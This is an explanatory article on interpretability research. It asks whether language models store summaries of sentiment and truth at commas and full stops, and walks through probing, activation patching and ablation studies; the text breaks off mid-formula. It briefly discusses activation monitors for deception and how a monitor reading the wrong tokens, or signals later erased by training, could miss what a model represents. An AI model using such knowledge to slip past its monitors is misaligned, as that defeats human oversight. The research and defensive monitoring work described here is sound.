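# Punctuation and delimiter tokens as places where language models consolidate judgments

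## How a language model stores information at each token

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks, newlines, and the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. For every token, including punctuation, the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Several studies since 2023 have found that the vectors at commas, full stops and other delimiters (tokens that separate stretches of text) hold a summary of the text before them, such as whether a review was favourable or a statement true. Other studies have found the same information spread over many tokens, or have found delimiters that receive much of the model's attention but hold almost no information.

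To flag deception or harmful intent while a model is in use, developers can run a small classifier, called an activation monitor, on these vectors. If models gather their judgments at particular tokens, a monitor that reads only other tokens may miss them.

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table and fetches a starting vector, the embedding. At that stage one comma is much like another. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector that came in. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ therefore does this:

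$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{feedforward}_i^{\ell}$$

The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at that token, and its value at one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. Because the blocks only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. Attention heads can recover that information many layers later, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds its analysis on this property.

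The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and the token's own embedding mostly occupies a small fraction of them. Elhage and colleagues believe the rest often holds information about other tokens. A comma, which means little by itself, could therefore carry a lot of information about the surrounding text.

### How an attention head moves information

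The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so attention is the only operation that moves information between token positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions.

An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the activation at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$, scales it, and puts the resulting scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1:

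$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j$$

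In an attention head, queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. A comma may therefore receive an attention weight of 0.9 and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, also receive weight regardless of their content, so attention weights alone are poor evidence that a comma stores information.

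### The causal mask and the end of a clause

In both formulas the sum stops at $i$. This restriction is called the causal mask. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a grid of numbers that the model adds to the scores before the softmax. The number is 0 for the current token and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight.

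The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. This is true of the embeddings, since the embedding at position $i$ depends only on token $i$. If it is true after one layer, it is also true after the next, because the next layer's heads read only from positions up to $i$ and its feed-forward block reads only from $i$ itself. Two texts that begin with the same tokens therefore have identical activations over those tokens, "by construction", as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) puts it. That paper gets around the limit by feeding the text in twice, so that early words in the second copy can carry information from the end of the first. Some models that turn whole texts into single vectors drop the mask altogether, though *Causal2Vec* (2025) found that many do not benefit.

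*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses stories built from a template. A story could begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible." It then describes a second person's taste in parties, mentions an invitation to a gala, and ends with "John feels very", which the model has to continue. The researchers compare the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

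At "hates", the activation can depend on two words. It can register that John dislikes something, but the object is open, and if the text goes on "hates missing parties" the meaning turns round. At "parties", every word of the clause is in view, and it is tempting to stop there. But the activation at "parties" is the same, number for number, whether the next token is a comma or the start of "thrown by his boss". Only the comma marks the clause as closed. It is the first position from which the whole clause, end included, is visible. (A comma is a weaker signal than a full stop, since "John hates parties, weddings and christenings" starts the same way.)

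The activation at the comma can therefore fully represent John's dislike of parties, but not that he avoids them. "John hates parties, but goes to all of them" produces the same activation at the comma, so a classifier reading it could only guess from the dislike whether John will go. At the full stop of the original sentence, the activation can also reflect that John stays away and that "them" means parties.

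The comma is the first token where the model could store a summary of the clause, but this doesn't show that it stores one there. Every later token, including the repeated name "John", can also draw on the whole clause. A later attention head that needs John's mood could attend to "hates" and "parties" and combine them itself, or it could attend to the comma, where an earlier head has already combined them. In the second case the comma is a summary token, meaning that its activation holds information about the preceding text that the model later uses. Only experiments can show which route a model takes.

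### Reading an activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. The linear kind computes one weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation $h$, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples, and the researchers then score the probe on examples that they held back. A simpler recipe needs no fitting. Collect activations from a set $P$ of positive cases and a set $N$ of negative ones, and subtract the averages:

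$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

The difference of means, $w$, is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. If commas after liked things average (3, 1) and commas after disliked things average (1, 1), then $w$ is (2, 0). The score of a new activation $h$ is $w \cdot h$, so the second coordinate, which has the same average in both classes, doesn't affect it. This method can give nearly the same direction as training a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two directions, where 1 would mean they were the same. Which token to read, or how to combine scores from several tokens (the pooling rule), is a separate choice.

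Many studies report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gets 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold, but a monitor in use does need one, and AUROC does not give the false alarm rate at that threshold.

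A flexible enough probe can score well by learning from accidents in the data. To account for this, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend a control task in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from that of the real probe. The difference is the real probe's selectivity. A probe can also score badly when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode, and a linear probe may fail on a curved arrangement of activations that a more flexible probe reads well.

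### Changing an activation: patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for this method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

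*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

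The same method works for John's comma. Researchers can save the comma's activation from a run on "John loves parties," and insert it into a run on "John hates parties,". The words before the comma still express dislike, so if the patch makes "excited" more likely relative to "nervous" at the end of the story, later positions must have received John's attitude at least partly from the comma. A patch at one layer may not last, because attention heads in later layers can read "hates" again and write the dislike back into the comma's activation, so patching experiments normally repeat the patch at many layers.

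Ablation removes information without putting in any from another story. It comes in several strengths:

- Zero ablation replaces the whole activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with an average, for instance the average activation of all commas in a dataset. The position still looks like a comma but has lost what was particular to this one.
- Directional ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along a direction $w$, usually one that a probe has found:

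$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w$ = (2, 0), an activation of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). This sets the first coordinate, which the probe used, to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

Zero ablation is the crudest of these methods. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that it can push a model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and a drop in performance may then reflect only how unusual the input is. Directional ablation is much narrower, but it can leave traces of the property behind or damage other properties that lie along the same direction.

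### Three tests for a summary

A claim that a delimiter token holds a summary has to pass three tests.

1. **Can a probe decode the information at that position?** It should beat chance, and beat a control task with random labels.
2. **Is it more than the identity of the token or its neighbours?** A probe at "hates" can detect dislike by recognising the word, and a probe at the comma can do so if a head has merely copied the word across.
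3. **Does the model use it?** Patching or ablating the position should change the output.

The second test is the easiest to skip. One way to run it is to hold the nearby words fixed and vary the meaning. "John still hates parties," and "John no longer hates parties," end in the same tokens, so a probe that tells the two commas apart is using more than the last few words. Another way is to exclude the obvious positions. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) ranks tokens by J-Lens loudness, a score that predicts how well a probe can decode a concept at a given token. In a task about moving through a grid, the top tokens were, as expected, the words UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. After the researchers removed those words and two neighbours on either side, the loudest token left in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was the comma, with 1,051 occurrences. This result only partly passes the test, because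 many of the remaining tokens are inside coordinates such as (7, 1), and two successive coordinates reveal the direction of a move without naming it.

A position can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose a toy model stores John's attitude as one number at the verb, $v$, and again at the comma, $c$, with +1 for liking and −1 for disliking, and that both positions hold the correct value for "no longer hates". The model's score for "excited" minus its score for "nervous" is $2v$. A probe on $c$ has an AUROC of 1 and also passes the second test, but setting $c$ to zero or replacing it with the value from another story doesn't change the output. In a real transformer, this happens when later heads give the comma no attention weight, or when their value matrices map the direction that encodes the attitude to zero.

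Now suppose the difference is $v + c$. If John hates parties, the difference is −2, and ablating the comma changes it to −1. The comma supplied half the difference, but the answer is still "nervous", so a count of flipped answers shows no effect. Suppose instead that the model uses $c$ only when $v$ is missing. Ablating the comma alone then has no effect on any measure. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere, but the information may have been both at the comma and elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also note that redundant copies or other pathways can preserve the behaviour after ablation.

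The gap also appears in real models, though less cleanly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of component features. The paper ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's True or False answer responded to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements the contrast was weaker, about 12% against 8.5%. The probe's direction as a whole does influence the answers, but many of the features it weights heavily fail the third test.

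A token can also influence the answer even when probes can barely read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such tokens in the middle layers of image models that count objects. It also found final-layer tokens from which probes could read the count but which had no influence on the answer. A weak probe result at a comma therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses information stored there.

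The third test is indispensable for a claim about how a model works. It matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect, and Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can do this without causal evidence. The risk is that further training could erase a signal the model doesn't use without changing its behaviour, because the model's own task does nothing to preserve that signal.

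## Sentiment and truth judgments found at commas and full stops

In 2023 two studies reported that language models gather information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it. Tigges and colleagues found this for sentiment in Pythia-2.8b, but in GPT-2 small, a smaller model, they found the summary at a noun. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found something similar for the truth of factual statements in Meta's LLaMA models. These studies can show that a model is able to keep a summary at a comma or full stop, but not that today's far more capable models do.

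### A first summary, at a noun

Tigges and colleagues began with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a one-line film review: "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax. The researchers measured the logit difference, which here is the average logit of five positive words minus the average logit of five negative ones.

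The obvious way to do the task is for heads at the last token, "is", to attend straight back to the adjective and the verb. Some heads do exactly that. To find out what else was going on, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves every other route alone. They started from the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads on which the important heads depended. They ended with nine, which they name by layer and number, so that 7.1 is head 1 in layer 7:

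1. At the second "movie", heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 attend to the adjective and the verb and add their sentiment to the residual stream.
2. At the final "is", heads 8.5, 9.2 and 9.10 read that sentiment from "movie".
3. Also at "is", heads 9.2, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read the adjective and the verb directly.

The word "movie" is neutral, but the model comes to store the reviewer's sentiment at that token. Tigges and colleagues named this pattern the summarization motif. The model collects information at a neutral token and later reads it from there instead of from the original words. They compare such a token to the classification token in BERT, an older language model whose designers set aside one token to represent the whole text. GPT-2's designers included no such token, but the model learned a substitute during training.

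In this circuit, though, the route through the summary has the smaller effect. Replacing what heads 7.1 and 7.5 pass on through the two main readers shifted the logit difference by only 7% and 4%. Replacing the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb, which feed both routes, flipped 97% of the answers. The output of attention heads mattered at the noun "movie", the first summary token that the study found, but not at the full stop, newline or colon between the opinion and the conclusion in the prompt.

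### Commas in a story about two people

Commas become relevant in the second task, the story about John and his dislike of parties. The smallest model that could do it was Pythia-2.8b, from a family of open research models, with 2.8 billion parameters. The task is harder because the story has two people with opposite tastes, and the ending may be about either. Every story therefore contains as much liking as disliking, so a running total over the whole text would be zero, and the model has to track which person holds each attitude.

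The researchers again worked back from the last token, "very". The five most important heads there attended mainly to the repeated "John" or to "feels". At those two tokens, heads attended most to the comma after "John hates parties". Part of the information about John's attitude therefore moves from the words to the comma, then to "John" and "feels", and finally to "very". Head 12.17 carries out much of the middle step, from the comma to "John" and "feels". Three other heads (12.2, 14.4 and 20.10) take part in both that step and the last one, since later heads can read what earlier heads write at "John".

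A comma can receive a large attention weight and contribute nothing, so Tigges and colleagues also multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, and the comma still scored highest. In path patching, replacing what heads 12.2 and 12.17 received from the comma also did more damage than replacing what they received from the other words in the phrase. But the heads attended to those other words too, and the study did not fully identify which heads write to the comma.

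### How much of the attitude the comma carries

A further experiment measured the division between words and commas. The researchers took a story in which John hates parties and replaced value vectors with those from a story in which John loves them. The second person's taste changed in the opposite direction.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole preference phrases, commas included | −75% |
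| Words before the commas, with the commas kept as they were | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

Throughout, the researchers froze the model's attention, so that every head kept the attention weights it had in the unpatched run. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, which are computed from the activations that a patch changes, so a patch can alter which tokens the heads attend to as well as what they copy. Without freezing, a small effect from patching a comma could mean either that the comma held little information or that later heads had stopped attending to it. With the weights frozen, the patch changes only the content that the heads copy.

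Freezing attention prevents the model from compensating, so the −37% describes how much Pythia-2.8b relies on the commas in an ordinary run. It doesn't measure how well the model would do without them, because the model might recover much of the loss from "hates" and "parties" if its attention could change.

For the middle row, the researchers held the commas' activations at their original values. Otherwise, changing "hates" to "loves" would also have changed the comma's activation, which is built from the words before it. The −38% is therefore the effect of what later positions get directly from the words, and the −37% is the effect of what they get through the comma.

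The two partial effects add up to the effect of the whole phrase, as they would in the toy model $v + c$ if the verb and the comma contributed almost equally. Neither part alone reverses the average answer. Tigges and colleagues therefore call the comma a partial bottleneck. With a full bottleneck, the effect would have been near zero for the words and near −75% for the commas.

Another result suggests that reading a summary is a separate function from reading the words themselves. The researchers measured how much each head's contribution fell under the two kinds of patch. Some heads were affected mainly by changes to the words, others mainly by changes to the comma, and one strongly by both. If heads were drawn to any token that carried sentiment, the two sets should have been much the same.

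### Full stops and distance

The researchers then tested whether the model relies more on punctuation when the relevant phrase is further back. They shortened the preferences to sentences such as "John loves parties." and inserted irrelevant text after each one, for instance about the colour of a hat. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the words before them.

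| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of words | Implied share of the full stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes the two effects add up, as they did for the commas. On that assumption, the share of the information that the full stops supply rises from less than a quarter to slightly more than half.

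The trend is steady, and it would matter a great deal if it continued, because deployed models take inputs of thousands of tokens. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, but they call the result a first step, and 22 tokens is only about a line and a half of print. The ratio could also rise because the words lose influence with distance while the full stops keep theirs. A template's wording seems to affect the ratio as much as a dozen tokens of filler do. In the original story, the same ratio for commas is 37 to 38, or 0.97, though only a few words follow each comma before the sentence ends.

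### Real film reviews, and where 76% and 36% come from

Results from templates may not carry over to ordinary prose, so the study's most important experiment uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human labels. The researchers added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

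They then removed sentiment along a single direction, which they had found with distributed alignment search. This method starts from an arbitrary direction and adjusts it until swapping activations along it between a positive and a negative text changes the model's answer as much as possible. The researchers warn that the method can overfit, but a direction they fitted on the toy film reviews also worked on the treebank. Patching along it in a single layer of a smaller model, Pythia-1.4b, flipped 53.5% of the answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

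| Ablation in Pythia-2.8b | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole activation replaced by the average comma, at commas only | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions, at every token | under 1% | over 99% |

The abstract gives the first two results in another form, as shares of above-chance accuracy. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so the model has 50 points to lose:

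$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = 76\% \qquad\qquad \frac{100 - 82}{100 - 50} = 36\%$$

Both figures are shares of the same 50 points, although the abstract's phrasing ("nearly half of which (36%)") could be misread as making the 36% a share of the 76%. The commas account for 18 of the 38 lost points, or 47%, which is the "nearly half" in the abstract.

The calculation takes 50% as the floor. An answer counted as correct only if the right word was also among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so a model that could not detect the sentiment could have scored below 50%. With a lower floor, both percentages would be somewhat lower, but their ratio would not change.

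That ratio is also less secure than it looks because it depends on the metric. Measured by logit difference, the commas account for 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it gives most weight to reviews on which the model was nearly undecided. The figure of "nearly half" is correct for accuracy, but "a quarter" better describes how much of the signal passes through the commas.

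Even a quarter is a lot for one punctuation mark. The experiment did not select commas that close an opinion, so the figure also covers commas in lists and after names. As the third row of the table shows, replacing the commas' whole activations did no more harm than removing only the sentiment direction, so nearly everything the commas contribute to this task appears to lie along that direction.

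The experiment uses random directions as a control for the direction, but it would have been much stronger with a matching control for the position, such as removing sentiment from an equal number of articles or prepositions. If "the" and "of" had carried as much sentiment as the commas, the finding would be that sentiment spreads over all later tokens, and punctuation would have no special role.

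### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark studied simple factual statements, such as claims about where a city is or what a Spanish word means. To find where LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true, they used a prompt with two labelled examples, one true and one false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

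In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations had a clear influence. Group (a) is at the name of the city and probably just encodes which city it is. Group (c) is at the end of the prompt in later layers and holds the answer. When the researchers converted its activations directly into next-token scores, words like "true" ranked highest.

Group (b) lies between them, at the last word of the statement and the full stop. By then the model has read the whole statement but not yet the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark proposed that these activations represent whether the statement is true, and they used the layer 15 activations at the full stop for the rest of their analysis of this model.

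The patch alone can't establish this, because it carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including the city's name. If the full stop merely held a copy of "Toronto", later heads could compare it with "Canada" and reach the same answer. Group (b) also covers two tokens, so its result is not about punctuation alone.

Marks and Tegmark had other reasons for choosing the full stop. Early in the project, they noticed that closing punctuation attended surprisingly strongly to the word "not". They also point out that a statement's truth value can change until the full stop. "Seventy-five is larger than seventy" is true, but if the next token is "eight", the number becomes seventy-eight and the statement is false. Activations at the last word also tended to cluster by the word itself, such as the name of the country, which makes a probe there harder to interpret.

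LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, showed the same pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. Whether the model summarises a statement at its end can therefore depend on the subject. Summarisation also doesn't simply increase with scale, although one might expect that from the suggestion by Tigges and colleagues that larger models summarise more. However, a weak patching result doesn't prove that the information is missing. The experiment replaces one activation at a time, so if the 70B model stores the truth of a translation at several tokens, no single replacement would have much effect.

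### Can a probe read it there?

The first of the three tests for a summary is whether a probe can decode the information at that position. *The Geometry of Truth* has the better evidence on this test, because its probes use activations from the full stop itself. The first version of the paper used LLaMA-13B, where probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 92% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have been relying on particular words.

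Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions on adjectives and checked them on words, and they report no decoding accuracy for commas. The evidence that commas hold sentiment is only indirect and comes from the damage done by removing it. This gap in the evidence is not serious, because removing a direction could hardly have changed the answers if nothing had been stored along it.

### Is it more than a copy of nearby words?

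The second test is harder to pass, and the party stories fail it. Their first verb is always "hates" or "loves" and its object is always "parties", so a comma that held only a copy of the verb would produce all the patching results. The treebank provides better evidence because a review usually contains several opinion words and the researchers had fitted the sentiment direction on other text. Even there, a comma could hold only a rough tally of positive and negative words, with no information about how they fit together.

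Tigges and colleagues tested how GPT-2 small handles negation, using 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it". They measured the sentiment of the negated word along the direction found by distributed alignment search, and it changed sign between layer 1 and layer 10 in 96% of cases. The model does take account of "don't", but they measured this at "doubt", not at the full stop, so the result shows only that a corrected value was available to later punctuation tokens.

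Marks and Tegmark measured the effect of negation at the full stop. They found the direction from false to true statements about cities, first for plain statements and then for negated ones such as "The city of Toronto is not in Canada." In LLaMA-13B, the two directions were opposite at layer 8 and at right angles by layer 10. They would be the same if the full stop held only truth.

At layer 8, the full stop apparently holds whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of "not". A match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false, hence the opposite directions. For layer 10, Marks and Tegmark suggest that the match is still there and that the truth of the statement has appeared beside it. A small example shows why this would give a right angle. Suppose the model stores truth along $t = (1, 1)$ and the match along $m = (-1, 1)$. In plain statements the two always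 agree, and in negated statements they always disagree, so going from false to true means moving along

$$t + m = (0, 2) \quad \text{for plain statements}, \qquad t - m = (2, 0) \quad \text{for negated ones.}$$

These are perpendicular, and their average is $(1, 1)$, the truth direction. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of truth and match. When the training data contain both kinds, the match cancels out, and such probes generalised better in the experiments.

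On this account, the full stop carries information that no single word in the sentence supplies, but that information takes a few layers to form. A probe applied to the full stop two layers too early would classify "Toronto is not in Canada" as true.

Plausibility is another possible explanation, since true sentences are usually more common than false ones. The researchers tested this by training probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did poorly on negated statements, where the likely wording is often false. For example, LLaMA-13B's most likely continuation of "China is not a country in" was "Asia".

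### Does the model use it?

Pythia-2.8b consolidates sentiment at punctuation tokens. The patching and the treebank ablations both support this, and the random directions rule out the possibility that any interference would have done the same harm. It is unclear how far this holds in other models, since *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found heavy dependence on punctuation in the later layers of GPT-2 and much less in DeepSeek and Gemma models.

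In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark tested truth judgments by changing LLaMA-13B's activations. They gave the model five labelled statements about Spanish words, then an unlabelled one. At layer 10, they added a multiple of a truth direction to the activations at the unlabelled statement's last word and closing punctuation if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. The table gives the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" after this change. Without the change, the average difference was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones.

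| Source of the direction | False statements, pushed towards true | True statements, pushed towards false | Strength of the two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.23 | −0.01 | 15 and 14 |
| City statements, difference of means | 0.25 | −0.77 | 4 and 6 |
| City statements and their negations, difference of means | 0.43 | −0.79 | 15 and 9 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.23 | −0.19 | 7 and 15 |

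In the third row, a direction derived entirely from statements about cities made the model call true translations false, with an average probability of 89%. Applying the same direction at the end of the other statements in the prompt had no effect. This ties the effect to the statement being judged and rules out a direction that simply makes the model say "TRUE" wherever it is applied.

Two other results in the table are less reassuring. A strength of 1 would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe, so the best results needed pushes of 9 and 15 times that distance. Activations so far from the usual range may affect the model in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Also, the direction from likely text, which should have little to do with truth, moved false statements from −0.45 to 0.23, as far as logistic regression on the city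 statements did. Marks and Tegmark call the effect of the likely-text directions small and inconsistent. That is fair for true statements, where it was far weaker than the effect of the two difference-of-means truth directions, but the shift for false statements was not small.

The pushes also changed the activations at the last word and the punctuation together. They support the claim that LLaMA-13B uses what it stores at the end of a statement, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from "floor" and how much from the full stop after it. The sentiment study gives stronger evidence here because its researchers patched and ablated punctuation separately.

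### Whether these are judgments

The word "judgment" is misleading for sentiment, because it suggests that the model has weighed a question and reached a conclusion. The comma after "John hates parties" holds John's attitude, which the text states outright, and the commas in a film review hold the reviewer's. A probe that finds negative sentiment at these commas is detecting the model's representation of another person's attitude, not the model's own opinion of parties or the film.

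Truth fits the term "judgment" better than sentiment does. Nothing in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." indicates that the statement is false, so the model has to compare it with what it learned in training. The model does this without being asked. In the probing experiments, the input was only the statement, and the activations for true and false statements still separated at the full stop.

But the value may reflect what is widely believed, or what educated people believe, rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish these possibilities because they restricted themselves to simple, uncontroversial statements. Distinguishing them would require statements for which the model has evidence that common opinion is wrong, and their main datasets deliberately exclude such cases.

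They also exclude deception from what they mean by truth. A model might store "false" at the full stop whether it is reading someone else's false statement, writing one to mislead, or following an instruction to answer incorrectly. The stored value describes the sentence but not the reason for it. Tigges and colleagues hoped that tools like theirs would eventually help detect deception, but thought it a bit naive to expect a single direction for deception.

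A judgment should also be settled, but the value at a comma can't be, because the causal mask prevents it from reflecting the rest of the sentence. It is closer to a running summary of the text so far. The word "judgment" fits best at a full stop after a complete factual statement, because the sentence has ended and the model has had to use its own knowledge.

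## How much text punctuation tokens hold, and how far models depend on them

A single property such as sentiment or truth may need only one direction in an activation with thousands of coordinates. A full stop could hold much more, perhaps every word of its sentence in order. Some researchers train a decoder to recover that text from the punctuation token. Others remove the token's contents and measure how much the model's performance drops. The two methods can give different results, because models don't use everything a decoder can recover, and a model can depend heavily on a token that holds a single bit. Decoders have recovered text in every model these studies tried, but how much models depend on punctuation tokens varies sharply.

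### Rebuilding a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a second model to reconstruct everything before a token from that token alone. For the token at position $i$, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the text through the model and collect the activations at position $i$ from every layer.
2. Combine them into one vector $e_i$ with a trained pooling layer and a small feed-forward network.
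3. Give $e_i$ to a trainable copy of the original model, which tries to write out the preceding text.

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy assigns to the true text:

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A low score means good recovery. The score is about 6.9 if the copy gives each of ten preceding tokens a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives each a probability of 0.9.

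The researchers trained this system on simple stories and textbook-like material, then scored tokens in random fragments of Wikipedia. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" and "a" had some of the best average scores. Prepositions also scored well, while nouns and adjectives were the hardest tokens to recover earlier text from. Commas and full stops therefore belong to a larger group of tokens that mean little by themselves. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these tokens to aggregate memory or overall meaning.

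The score alone can't establish that. The copy is a capable language model, so it can predict some of the text even from an empty vector, and the formula doesn't subtract that baseline. Some of the gap between "the" and a noun could come from the kind of text that tends to precede each. The score also pools all layers, so it doesn't show where in the model the text is easiest to recover. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder's design and training data may affect the result.

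They also found that tokens with good scores tend to change more linearly from one layer to the next, as one might expect if the layers mostly pass stored text along. The abstract calls this correlation strong, which overstates it. Across 13 models, it ranges from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b.

### Unpacking a full stop

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained decoders, which they call period-unpacking models, to reconstruct the preceding list or sentence from the activation at a full stop. They applied a stricter standard, counting an answer as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

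They tested seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each, they read the full stop at five depths, from the first layer to the last, and trained separate decoders for each layer and type of text.

| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb and object | "The spy helped the poet" | 100% in every model and layer |
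| List of three to five nouns | "lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber" | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentence | "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" | Typically above 50% |

These figures are high for such a strict test, but the texts are drawn from a limited set. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are only 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 simple sentences, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. A list of five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 bits. The activations have between 1,600 and 5,376 coordinates, and the decoders were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of texts of the same kind. The results don't show that a decoder could recover an arbitrary newspaper sentence from the activation at its full stop.

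Exact recovery also doesn't mean that the model has summarised anything. Recovery was already perfect for simple sentences in the first layer, where the full stop has received the output of just one attention block. As long as that output varies with the words and their order, a trained decoder can learn to recover them, even if the model hasn't yet worked out anything about the sentence.

To find out what form the record takes, McCoy and colleagues approximated each activation with a formula that has one vector $f_i$ for each word and another, $r_i$, for its position:

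$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

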